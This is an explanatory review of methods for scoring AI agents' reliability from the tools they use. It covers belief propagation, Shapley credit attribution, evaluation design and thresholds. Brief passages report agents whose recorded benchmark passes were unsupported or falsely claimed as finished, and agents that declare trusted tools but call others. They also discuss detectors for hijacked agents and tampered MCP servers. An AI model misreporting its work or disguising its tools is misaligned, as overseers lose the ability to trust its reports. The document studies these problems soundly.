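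Agents correspond to machines and resources to files, so Polonium's successful step, from machines to files, is like scoring a tool by the agents that use it. The database's operator mainly wants to score an agent by its tools, which is the step that failed. The formula that replaced it doesn't help her much, because it is secret and relied on other information about each machine. The paper also tests only the file scores, so it doesn't show whether the recalculated machine reputations were accurate.

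A Symantec patent comes closer to what she needs. *Communication-based reputation system* (Nachenberg and Satish, 2014) proposes scoring a network host by the reputations of the software that communicates with it, then scoring other software by the hosts it contacts. Nachenberg also worked on Polonium. The patent shows that judging software by its contacts is not a new idea, but it isn't evidence that the method is accurate.

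### A thousand copies of one agent

Belief propagation multiplies messages as if each were separate evidence. With Polonium's link potential, one neighbour with a belief of 0.9 moves an unknown node only from 0.5 to 0.5008. Each such neighbour multiplies the odds by about 1.0032, so a thousand of them raise the belief to 0.96.

That would be reasonable if the operator had a thousand independently built agents that all used the unit converter. If they are a thousand copies of one agent, somebody chose the converter only once, and the belief should stay near 0.5008. The calculation doesn't distinguish the two cases. The copies can come from people innocently using a popular template, although an attacker could also create them deliberately.

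A stronger link potential makes the problem much worse. This table gives the belief of an unknown node whose neighbours all have a belief of 0.9:

| Link potential | 1 neighbour | 10 neighbours | 1,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ± 0.001 (Polonium) | 0.5008 | 0.508 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 ± 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.579 | practically 1 |
| 0.5 ± 0.3 (80% agreement) | 0.74 | 0.99997 | practically 1 |

A tiny potential is a crude protection against copies because it discounts all evidence equally. Ten good agents from ten unrelated developers then barely affect the score. No single potential can be right for both these ten agents and a thousand copies.

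It would be better to merge the copies into one node before running the algorithm. For agents that are related but not identical, the operator could borrow a correction from survey statistics, which treats n equally correlated observations as worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand agents count as about ten, and the belief in the example drops from 0.96 to 0.508. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it drops to 0.57. The formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. The operator could estimate r by checking how often agents from the same developer fail on the same jobs.

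Resources have the same problem. Ten tools from one MCP server may reflect a single decision to connect to that server, so counting them separately could make an agent look far better or worse than the evidence justifies. Polonium probably had this problem too, since many of a computer's 780 files would have come with Windows.

### AESOP links files that appear together

*Guilt by Association* (Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau, 2014) describes AESOP, a system that looks for files that tend to appear on the same machines. It measures the overlap between two files as the number of machines that have both, divided by the number that have either. It treats files with an overlap above 0.5 as closely related.

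Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so AESOP hashes the files ten times in a way that similar files tend to land in the same bucket. Two files with an overlap of 0.9 have about a 99% chance of sharing at least one bucket, compared with 1% for an overlap of 0.5. Belief propagation then runs on a graph of files and buckets, with a link potential of 0.99 for matching states and 0.01 for opposite ones. Such a strong potential is reasonable because most groups of related files were nearly all good or nearly all bad.

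Tamersoy and colleagues tested AESOP on files that Symantec had not yet labelled on 6 November 2013 but had labelled by 1 February 2014. AESOP detected 99.61% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the good ones. After a week, Symantec's existing technology, including Polonium, had not labelled 79% of the malicious files and 99% of the good ones. The false positive rate is less certain than it looks, because 0.01% of the 17,997 good files in the test is about two files.

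AESOP also sacrificed coverage for accuracy. The sample contained 43.4 million files after the researchers removed those found on four machines or fewer. AESOP discarded 40.6 million of these because no chain of shared buckets connected them to a labelled file. The researchers defended this choice because removing a harmless system file can break a customer's computer, and they considered even a 0.1% false positive rate far too high. The operator could similarly leave an agent unscored when the graph contains little evidence about it.

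AESOP's measure of overlap could also help her find copies. Two agents with ten tools each, nine of them shared, have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. If most other agents use quite different tools, the two probably came from the same template and should share a node. If the nine are tools that nearly everyone uses, the overlap is much weaker evidence of a shared template.

### Infected computers and the domains they contact

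Security researchers have also applied belief propagation to logs of which computers contacted which internet domains. Such logs resemble an agent's contact log more than a list of installed files does. *Detecting Malicious Domains via Graph Inference* (Manadhata, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) used seven months of web logs from a large company. With labels for only 1.45% of the nodes, the method detected 95.2% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.68% of harmless ones.

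*Inferring A State Of Behavior Through Marginal Probability Estimation* (Manadhata, Yadav and colleagues, 2013), an earlier patent application from the same group, sends messages both ways, including the direction that caused problems in Polonium. It gives every computer a prior of 0.5 and produces a belief for each computer as well as each domain. The link potential was 0.51 for matching states and 0.49 for opposite ones. A second version used 0.75 and 0.25 when the computer was harmless, and kept 0.51 and 0.49 when it was infected. Detection stayed about the same, but the calculation converged at least three times faster. Messages in both directions can therefore work in practice, though the published accuracy figures are for domains, and the computers' scores might be much worse.

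*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (Oprea, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes a different method, which starts from computers known to be infected. In each round, it scores the rare domains those computers contacted, labels the most suspicious as malicious and treats every other computer that contacted them as infected. The researchers call this belief propagation, but it uses score thresholds instead of the usual message passing.

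On 20 simulated attacks, half of which the researchers used for tuning, the method flagged 60 domains, 59 of them malicious, and missed four malicious ones. In a month of real traffic at a large company, it flagged 375 domains. In manual checks, 289 of these (77%) were classed as malicious or suspicious, and 98 of those were new to both the company and VirusTotal, a service that combines many virus scanners. "Suspicious" included domains that no longer responded, so the share that were really malicious may be lower.

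Treating every visitor as infected was less risky because Oprea and colleagues considered only domains that no computer in the organisation had visited before and that fewer than ten computers contacted in a day. This filter cut the company's daily list from about 600,000 domains to 59,000. An operator could similarly distrust every user of a tool that exists only to commit fraud, but doing the same for postmark-mcp would be unfair to its ordinary users, who had no reason to suspect it.

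Good results on domains can also reflect an easy test. *MANTIS* (2025) criticises earlier graph methods for often using only popular sites as their harmless examples, which produces classifiers that work poorly on other sites. *CGraph* (2022), for example, took its harmless domains from the 10,000 most visited sites, and reported that 92.17% of the domains it flagged were malicious and that it found 99.41% of the malicious ones. *MANTIS* used a more representative set. A test on agents could be too easy in the same way if it compared PubMed with known malware, because the operator needs to tell a decent unit converter from a slightly broken one.

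*CGraph* found that scoring a domain from only the nodes within two links gave nearly the same result as using the whole graph. Applying the same limit to a contact graph should reduce the computation needed to score an agent. The nodes within two links of an agent would include its tools and the other agents that use them.

### How agents and tools differ from machines and files

A file is usually either malware or not, while an agent's reliability is a matter of degree and depends on the task. An agent that works well 70% of the time doesn't fit neatly into either of the two states. The operator could define "reliable" as succeeding on at least 90% of a given kind of job. A belief of 0.7 would then mean a 70% chance that the agent meets that standard, not a 70% success rate.

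Files also have more stable identities than tools. Polonium identifies a file by a hash of its contents, so any change creates a new node with no history. An MCP tool can change while keeping the same name and address, and it then keeps the beliefs inferred from its earlier behavior. *Marmite*, which passes reputation between files, the computers that downloaded them and the servers they came from, was still about as accurate six months after its designers tuned it. A score for a tool may not last as well.

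Another difference is that malware often makes an infected computer contact the attacker's server, so the contact is a direct symptom of the infection. Unreliability need not lead an agent to use unreliable tools. An unreliable agent may use the same search engine and code sandbox as other agents, and fail because its model reasons badly.

Agents also have fewer links than machines. A machine with 780 files provides plenty of evidence, even if much of it is repetitive, but the materials-science agent used only four resources in a month. Its score could depend almost entirely on its prior, and the operator has no separate reputation score like Symantec's to set that prior. If she gives every unknown agent a prior of 0.5, Polonium's link potential would leave this one at about 0.504 even if all four resources were certainly reliable. A link potential that assumed 80% agreement between agents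 and their resources would give it 0.996, so her choice of link potential would affect the score far more than anything the agent had done.

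## Separating an agent's contribution from that of its tools

Belief propagation can't show whether a bad unit converter is ruining the materials-science agent's results or is only a sign that the agent's operator is careless. To find out, the database's operator could have the agent do the same jobs with both its usual converter and a better one. Any consistent difference in success comes from the converter.

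In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. They gave 87 tasks to 18 combinations of model and harness (the program that runs the model's tool calls and decides what the model sees). Skills that experts selected for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Three of the combinations also tried skills they wrote themselves, and their pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points, whereas the expert-selected skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Wrong content in the self-written skills explains only part of the fall, because writing them also took effort away from the tasks, and the agents never found some of the skills.

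### Inheriting a score from declared components

If components affect results this much, their scores should help us estimate how well an agent with no record will perform. In a 2026 forum post, *The wrapper problem*, a developer who signs as Max proposed that a new agent declare its language model, MCP servers and other tools, and start with a score calculated from theirs. It would then earn credit only for its orchestration, meaning its prompts, its choice of when to use each tool, and its rules for retrying. Max measures this credit as the gap between the agent's actual results and those expected from its components. If the expected success rate is 70% and the agent achieves 78%, its credit is 8 points.

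The first of three objections Max himself raised to the idea is that when several tools contribute to one result, someone has to decide how much credit each deserves. Max thinks logs of tool calls work well enough for jobs like security audits, where they show which tool found what. In writing or open-ended reasoning, the effects of prompts and retries are so hard to separate from the model's output that the agent and its model may have to share one score.

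Another problem is that an agent can declare a respected tool and use a different one. Max's follow-up, *A two-layer model for attributing reputation across agent compositions*, would make agents buy a financial stake in every tool they declare. The stake gains or loses value as results come in. This seems weaker than Max suggests, because an agent that falsely names an excellent, popular tool owns a stake that other agents' good results keep valuable. The agent might even profit, while its own failures count against a tool it never called. Verified call records are a better remedy.

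The last objection is that tools are built from other tools. An MCP server may depend on an analysis library, which depends on a parser, and the protocol has to stop counting somewhere. Max would count only what agents declare. In a later post, *What does an agent-reputation layer actually need to own on-chain?*, Max accepts that credit must follow the whole chain when one agent delegates to another, but leaves open how far to trace it. Multiplying tools' scores can also give the wrong result when they share a dependency. If two tools fail only when their common parser fails, and the parser works 90% of the time, the chance that both tools work is 90%, but multiplying their scores gives 81%.

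One reply compared the plan to judging a person by scoring every part of them, and suggested keeping scores for whole agents alongside scores for components. Keeping both seems sensible, partly because a tool's score already reflects the agents that used it. A converter used mostly by excellent agents will score higher than it should, and a mediocre agent that declares it will get some credit for those agents' skill.

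### Four ways to combine the tools' scores

The proposal doesn't say how to calculate the inherited score, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose a materials service with a reliability of 0.95 accounts for 40% of an agent's tool use, a converter with a reliability of 0.60 for 20%, and a code sandbox with a reliability of 0.90 for the other 40%. The agent succeeds on 75% of its jobs.

| Rule | Inherited score | Agent's own credit | Suits jobs where |
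|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.82 | −7 points | each job needs one tool, and each tool gets a third of the jobs |
| Weight by use | 0.86 | −11 points | each job needs one tool, and some tools get more jobs than others |
| Minimum | 0.60 | +15 points | every job needs all three, and the tools tend to fail on the same jobs |
| Product | 0.51 | +24 points | every job needs all three, and the tools fail independently |

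The same agent appears to worsen its tools' results under two of the rules and to clearly improve them under the other two, so the credit it receives is meaningful only if the rule fits the work.

Building a materials dataset probably needs all three tools. If so, the chance that they all work is at most 0.60, the reliability of the weakest tool, and at least 0.45, which is the chance if no two tools ever fail on the same job. Using the minimum of the three reliabilities therefore gives the most optimistic estimate, and multiplying them gives an estimate between the two limits. One forum commenter wrote that nobody should trust an aeroplane without trusting the supplier of the screws in its wings, which is an argument for using the minimum.

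Multiplying the reliability scores of every tool in a long list can give a result that is far too pessimistic. Ten tools with a reliability of 0.95 each give 0.60, even if each job uses only two of them. The operator should multiply only the scores of the tools that a job needs. If she weights tools by use, she should count jobs instead of calls, because *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) points out that an agent may call a tool often and get little from it.

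None of the four rules accounts for backup tools. If an agent has two independent converters, each with a reliability of 0.60, and can tell when one is wrong, it gets a correct conversion 84% of the time. The rules also don't account for an agent's ability to notice and correct a bad result, which is the kind of skill that Max's credit is supposed to reward.

### Dividing credit between tools with Shapley values

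A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the components can be added. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of jobs without tools X and Y, 70% with only X, 60% with only Y, and 80% with both.

| Order | X adds | Y adds |
|---|---|---|
| X first, then Y | 30 points | 10 points |
| Y first, then X | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

X earns 25 points and Y earns 15, which together make up the full gain of 40. For n tools, the value of tool i is

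φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other tools, |S| is the number of tools in S, and v is the success rate with a given set. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in S come before i.

Removing one tool at a time is simpler, but here it would credit X with 20 points and Y with 10, leaving 10 unexplained. It also fails when one tool is a backup for another. If either of two converters is enough to raise success from 40% to 70%, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. If the agent instead needs both tools to get any gain, each gets credit for the full 30 points. Shapley values give each tool 15 points in both cases. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) found the same problem with backups in a real skill, where removing either of two matching parts barely changed the score but removing both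 clearly lowered it.

Shapley values can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components with a small language model. On questions that require several facts, tool use had a Shapley value of 17.7 points and a planning step had one of −2.9. On 100 maths problems, an agent with all five components got 24% right, compared with 43% for the best set of three. An agent with five good components may therefore deserve a lower starting score than one with three, and none of the four combination rules can reliably predict this.

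In the example, the agent still achieves 40% without X or Y. This figure understates the agent's contribution, because the other 40 points also depend on how well the agent uses the tools.

### Why exact attribution is expensive

Each tool can be present or absent, so testing every combination of n tools takes 2ⁿ tests. That is four tests for two tools, 256 for eight and more than a million for 20. Each test is a batch of agent runs, which can be slow and costly.

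Horovicz tests only a random sample of the combinations. For eight tools, this takes about 130 runs per prompt instead of 256. But testing half of the combinations for 20 tools would still take more than 500,000 runs. A better method is to draw a fixed number of random orders and add the tools one at a time in each order. With 200 orders, this means testing at most about 3,800 combinations for 20 tools, and using four times as many orders would halve the error.

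Horovicz also scores an answer by its similarity to the one the agent gives with all its tools, not by its correctness. A converter that made every answer wrong in the same way would therefore look important.

*Not All Skills Help* (2026) hides skills at random to estimate the effect of each one. The same method works for tools. If each tool is available in a random half of the runs, the operator can compare average success with and without it, and every run provides evidence about every tool. With three or more tools, however, the estimated effects may not add up to the total gain from the tools.

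Removing a tool isn't always a useful comparison, since an agent with no converter may be unable to do the job at all. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced parts of an agent with a basic default version. The operator could similarly compare a converter with an ordinary one.

Another reply to *The wrapper problem* suggested isolating what the agent itself adds by keeping the model and tools fixed and comparing different prompts, routing or retry rules on the same tasks. These matched runs need only a few versions of the agent. They compare one set of orchestration choices with another, which is more informative than crediting the agent with whatever the tools' scores don't explain.

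### The same tools can help one agent and hurt another

All these methods measure a tool's value in a particular agent. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 15 models used the same skills in the same harness, OpenHands, and their gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. The gain also depended on the harness. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

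*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in each of three harnesses on the same tasks, with and without skills. Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations, but on 32 of the 87 tasks they helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals are probably luck, because each comparison uses three runs with skills and three without. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task, with or without skills, would show a gain or a loss in 69% of such comparisons.

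One case is more convincing because the researchers could see what went wrong. On an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek passed all three runs without skills and timed out in all three with them. The skills recommended an exact optimisation method, and in one run DeepSeek set it up incorrectly and spent its time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills and harness. In one run its solver also stopped, and GPT-5.5 switched to an approximate method.

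Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, varied the model and the harness while matching the tasks and tool permissions. Here are some of their average scores on 45 coding tasks:

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |

DeepSeek is better in one harness and much worse in the other. Zhang and colleagues measure such effects with an interaction residual, which is the pair's score minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. They apply it to how often runs finish properly, but it can also be calculated for these scores. For MiniMax in OpenCode it is 62.8 − 46.7 − 47.5 + 40.4 = 9.0. The pairing therefore adds nine points that separate scores for the model and the harness could not predict.

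The gap can be much larger. On a test of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 in OpenCode and 12 in Codex CLI. Every Codex run finished normally, so the problem would not show up in a log of completed runs.

Experiments that keep the model fixed and add tools have also produced conflicting results. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) found that MCP tools lowered performance by an average of 9.5% across six models, while *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that they helped most models operate a computer. The tasks differed, and newer models may use tools better.

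Some studies suggest that the contributions can be separated more cleanly. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the sum of a model effect and a harness effect explained 98.9% of the variation in coding scores. But with 16 adjustable numbers for only 20 scores, a close fit was almost guaranteed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between model rankings from different harnesses ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so separate scores may work for some kinds of task but not others. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test 11 models in four harnesses with the same tools for each task, including tasks in materials science, but they have not yet published results.

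### Replacing the inherited score with direct evidence

An inherited score should therefore lose influence as checked results arrive. A simple rule is

score = (k × m + s) / (k + n)

where m is the inherited score, n is the number of checked jobs and s is the number that succeeded. The constant k says how many checked jobs the inherited score is worth. It has much the same form as the rule that Chard and colleagues use in Cairn, with m in place of the neutral 0.5.

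The right k depends on how much agents with the same inherited score differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of σ, a reasonable choice is

k = m × (1 − m) / σ² − 1

Li and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of σ. With the same skills and harness, the 15 models' pass rates ranged from 20.1% to 67.3%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For an inherited score of 0.51, this makes k about 20. That is probably too high if the operator knows only an agent's tools, because different harnesses would add to the spread. A higher k might be justified if the agent also declares its model and the operator can verify it.

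Here is how the score changes for the agent in the earlier example, which inherits 0.51 under the product rule and succeeds on 75% of its jobs:

| Checked jobs | Successes | Weight of inherited score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 83% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 15 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 75 | 17% | 0.71 |
| 500 | 375 | 4% | 0.74 |

If the operator had used the mean instead, the agent would have started at 0.82. With the same k, the scores under the two rules would differ by 0.15 after 20 jobs and 0.05 after 100, so a poor choice of rule matters less as the agent completes more jobs. However, an agent that abandons its identity gets the full inherited score back.

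The operator should calculate m from tool scores that exclude this agent's own jobs, so that the agent's results aren't counted twice. When the agent changes a tool, she should recalculate m and give the old results less weight, because they describe a different combination of agent and tools. For example, she could halve both s and n. An agent with 75 successes in 100 jobs would keep its observed success rate of 75%, but its new inherited score would count for 29% of the total instead of 17%.

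## Testing the scores and using them in decisions

The database's operator can now score an agent from its contacts in several ways, but she has no evidence yet that any of these scores predicts how well an agent will work. To test them, she needs agents whose work somebody has checked. She can calculate their scores without using the results of those checks, then see whether the agents with higher scores did better.

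### Designing the test

The test needs a cutoff date, such as 1 June. Scores and seeds should use only what the operator could have known before that date, and the checked jobs should come from after it. If she gives a tool a score of 0 because of a backdoor that nobody discovered until September, the scores will do better in the test than they could have done in her real decisions.

She should also put all agents from one operator or template in the same group, either the one she uses to tune the score or the one she uses to test it. Otherwise a good result may show only that the score detects the template.

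The score then has to beat simpler methods that are cheaper to run:

| Simple rival | What it means if the contact score does no better |
|---|---|
| Number of calls the agent has made | Busy agents are more reliable, and their choice of tools adds nothing |
| Number of clients the agent has | The score is a complicated measure of popularity |
| Average record of the operator's other agents | Contacts only reveal who built the agent |
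| The agent's own earlier checked jobs | Contacts add nothing once an agent has a record |

Agents with no earlier checked jobs need separate results, because they are the ones for which she most needs contacts.

If unreliable agents are rare, the comparison will be imprecise. With 1,000 test agents, 50 of them unreliable, a measured AUC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. Many differences between scoring rules would be too small to detect.

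Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested several ranking methods on real payments through x402, a system that lets agents pay for web services automatically. They set a cutoff date of 21 June 2026 and linked each buyer to the providers it had paid in the 90 days before. Each method then ranked the providers that the buyer had never paid, about 381 on average. The researchers checked which new provider the buyer paid first in the 30 days after the cutoff.

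| Ranking method | AUC | Ranked the buyer's next provider first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers the provider has | 0.807 | 3.7% |
| Number of its buyers that share another provider with this buyer | 0.880 | 23.2% |
| Anduin's graph method, weighting links by number of payments | 0.877 | 23.5% |
| The same method, weighting links by number of days with a payment | 0.881 | 25.5% |

Shared contacts were much more informative than popularity. But with links weighted by payments, the graph method beat a simple count of shared contacts by only about two buyers out of 813. Weighting by days did better, although it was the best of five weightings the researchers tried on the same buyers. Their main argument for the graph method is that it is harder to manipulate.

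The graph method also did better with a longer payment history. With a weighting based on dollars and fees, it ranked the right provider first for 12.9% of buyers when given 15 days of payments, and for 24.7% when given 30 days. This is another reason not to let contacts fade as fast as Cairn's ratings do.

The test treated the provider a buyer chose as the correct answer, whether or not its service was good. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers made such a choice, and they may not be typical. The test also scored providers by their buyers rather than agents by the tools they use.

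### Finding outcomes to test against

A recorded success may not be a real one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-examined results from five agent configurations on a benchmark of 108 tasks. It checked whether the benchmark's own grading supported each pass, whether the answer came from traceable computation, whether the agent had finished when it claimed to, and whether repeated runs gave similar results. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. The operator should therefore run each test job several times and check how the agent got its answer.

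Checking jobs this way is expensive, so many studies use an AI model as the judge. Chard and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B to judge comments on Moltbook, and it produced 14,966 ratings of the 5,000 agents. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. The low-rated comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting, not malicious. An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its upvotes (r = 0.03) or its karma (r = 0.02).

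This is good evidence that karma and the ratings measure different things. It doesn't show which is closer to reliability, because the reference standard was a model's judgement. The second model, Claude Sonnet, agreed closely with Gemma overall (r = 0.85) but less on middling comments, where their ratings differed by 0.23 on average. Both models could also be wrong where they agree.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. On one set of comparisons, a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between leading commercial models and open-weight ones was only 0.07. That is encouraging for the Moltbook study, since Gemma is open-weight and Claude isn't.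 However, the open-weight models in the test were much smaller than Gemma-4-31B and far less accurate than the commercial ones, so Gemma and Claude may share more errors than the 0.07 suggests.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. An AI judge could therefore make a poor agent look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate a judge's accuracy. The operator could do this by having experts check about a hundred of the jobs that the AI judge has rated.

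### Ranking and calibration

A score can rank agents well and still be wrong about how often they succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe three measures for comparing predictions with outcomes. They apply them to agents' confidence in their own work, but the same measures suit reputation scores:

- **AUC** measures ranking, in this case of agents that succeeded above those that failed. Ties count as half.
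- **Calibration error** compares scores with success rates. Group agents with similar scores, take the difference between each group's average score and its success rate, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.
- **The Brier score** reflects both. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better.

Suppose 200 agents each do one job and 160 succeed. Here is how three sets of scores compare:

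| Scores | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 for half the agents and 0.65 for the rest, matching their success rates | 0.73 | 0 | 0.138 |
| 0.40 for every agent that succeeds and 0.20 for every agent that fails | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.296 |

The first set is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between agents. The third set ranks the agents perfectly, but an operator who required a score of at least 0.5 would reject all of them.

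Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. If agents with scores around 0.4 succeed 90% of the time, the operator can relabel 0.4 as 0.9, provided she checks the new scale on different agents. But if every agent has the same score, relabelling can't show which ones are better. A good ranking is enough to choose the best agent available, but the operator also needs calibrated scores to set a threshold for admission.

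### Comparing agents that do the same kind of work

An agent that researches online fraud contacts malicious sites because that is its job. If the operator compares it with agents that build datasets, it will look suspicious however well it works. Take an invented group of 1,000 agents:

| | Reliable, among agents that contacted malicious sites | Reliable, among agents that didn't |
|---|---|---|
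| Dataset building | 12 of 30 (40%) | 783 of 870 (90%) |
| Security research | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All agents | 93 of 120 (78%) | 792 of 880 (90%) |

Contact with a malicious site is a serious warning sign for dataset builders but no warning sign at all for security researchers. The overall figures make it look like a mild warning sign for everyone, so relying on them is unfair to the researchers and too lenient towards the dataset builders.

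The operator can avoid this by estimating what each kind of contact means for each type of task separately. She should also calculate the AUC using only pairs of agents that do the same type of task. Otherwise a score could get a high AUC just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

Security scanners already have a similar problem. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that some false alarms about agent skills came from access to credentials, environment variables or configuration files. A skill for deploying software may need all of these.

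Comparing agents within task types has two difficulties. Some types will have few agents, so the operator may have to combine similar types or rely partly on the overall figures. She also needs a trustworthy source for the task type, ideally the client's description of the job. Inferring the type from an agent's contacts would group agents that commit fraud with agents that investigate it.

### When most of the flagged agents are reliable

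Suppose 5% of 1,000 agents are unreliable, and the operator's score correctly flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reliable agents | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged agents (30%) are unreliable. The score is still useful, because an agent's chance of being unreliable rises from 5% to 30% if it is flagged and falls to about 1% if it isn't. But if the operator bans every flagged agent, she will ban more than two reliable agents for each unreliable one.

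Reducing false alarms would help more than finding the ten unreliable agents that the score missed. If the score flagged all 50 unreliable agents, 34% of the flags would be correct. If it still found 40 but wrongly flagged only 5% of reliable agents, 46% of the flags would be correct.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with real detectors. One detector had an AUC of 0.879 but produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to find 80% of them. The share of correct alerts was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to distinguish from attacks. A test on agents that only build datasets would therefore overstate how well a score works where security researchers are common.

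The operator could start by deciding how many false alarms she can tolerate. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports its results this way for agent sessions with tampered MCP servers. The last column below applies one detector's results to a population in which 5% of cases are bad:

| Maximum share of harmless sessions flagged | Share of attacks detected | Share of flags that would be correct |
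|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.2% | 82% |
| 5% | 93.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 34% |

The strictest setting misses about 11 percentage points more attacks than the loosest, but its flags are correct far more often. The study set these thresholds on the same sessions it used for the results, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new sessions.

A flag is best treated as a reason to give the agent a test job. If the test were independent of the score and had the same error rates, about 42 of the 135 flagged agents would fail it, and 32 of those would be unreliable. That is 77% of the agents that failed, compared with 30% of all flagged agents. The operator would have tested 135 agents instead of 1,000.

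### Setting thresholds and hearing appeals

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose a successful job is worth G to the operator and a failed one costs her L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, admitting it is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + G)

If the harm from a failure equals the benefit of a success, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. The operator could therefore let an agent with a score of 0.7 read public records but not change them.

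*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes graduated authority of this kind, with limits on transactions and mandatory oversight for low-trust agents. Chishti and colleagues would similarly use reputation to decide how much access an agent gets and how closely to check its work. Graduated authority makes more sense than a single cutoff for admission because it keeps the effect of a small scoring error small.

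Limits are useful for trusted agents too. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that when a buyer bases a payment decision directly on a reputation score, the score does not limit how much money is at risk. An agent with a well-calibrated score of 0.99 still fails about once in a hundred jobs, and that failure could involve a very large payment.

Because 95 of the 135 flagged agents are reliable, the operator also needs a way to correct mistakes. She should tell the agent's owner which contacts lowered the score and which task type she assumed. The owner might then show that another agent used the same API key, that a client required the tool, or that the agent does security research. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a harder case, in which a trustworthy agent carries out a person's malicious instructions and its reputation suffers unfairly. If an appeal succeeds, the operator should correct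 the contact log and recalculate the whole graph, because the mistake may have affected other agents and tools.

### What happens when low-scored agents get no work

Chard and colleagues showed in a simulation how decisions can affect the evidence for later scores. They compared three ways for agents to choose which other agent to ask for an answer, then measured how well the resulting scores identified liars. They used F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accused agents that were liars and the share of liars that the scores identified.

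| How agents chose | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

Under the hard filter, agents with low scores stopped getting requests and therefore ratings, so there was never enough evidence to confirm which agents were lying. The F1 was only 0.07, which means that if every accusation was correct, the scores exposed fewer than 4% of the liars.

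The filter may still have given users good answers, because an agent that lies once and never gets another request does little harm, even if nobody proves that it is a liar. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that excludes insufficiently trusted agents before ranking the rest. In its experiments, task scores fell by only 3.5% when 40% of the agents were malicious. Other parts of the protocol may explain some of that, but good results are clearly possible with filtering.

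The greater harm is to agents that the filter excludes by mistake. Under Cairn's scoring rule, a new agent's score drops just below 0.5 after a single rating of 0 and never quite returns to 0.5 without new ratings. If the operator applied the filter literally, one unfair rating would therefore exclude an honest agent permanently. The operator could not discover the error, because she would see results only from agents she had admitted.

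### Reserving some work for low-scored agents

The operator can avoid this by giving a small share of jobs to randomly chosen agents with low scores. The results keep those agents' scores up to date. They also let her estimate how many of her flags are wrong, which she can't do using only the results of agents she admits.

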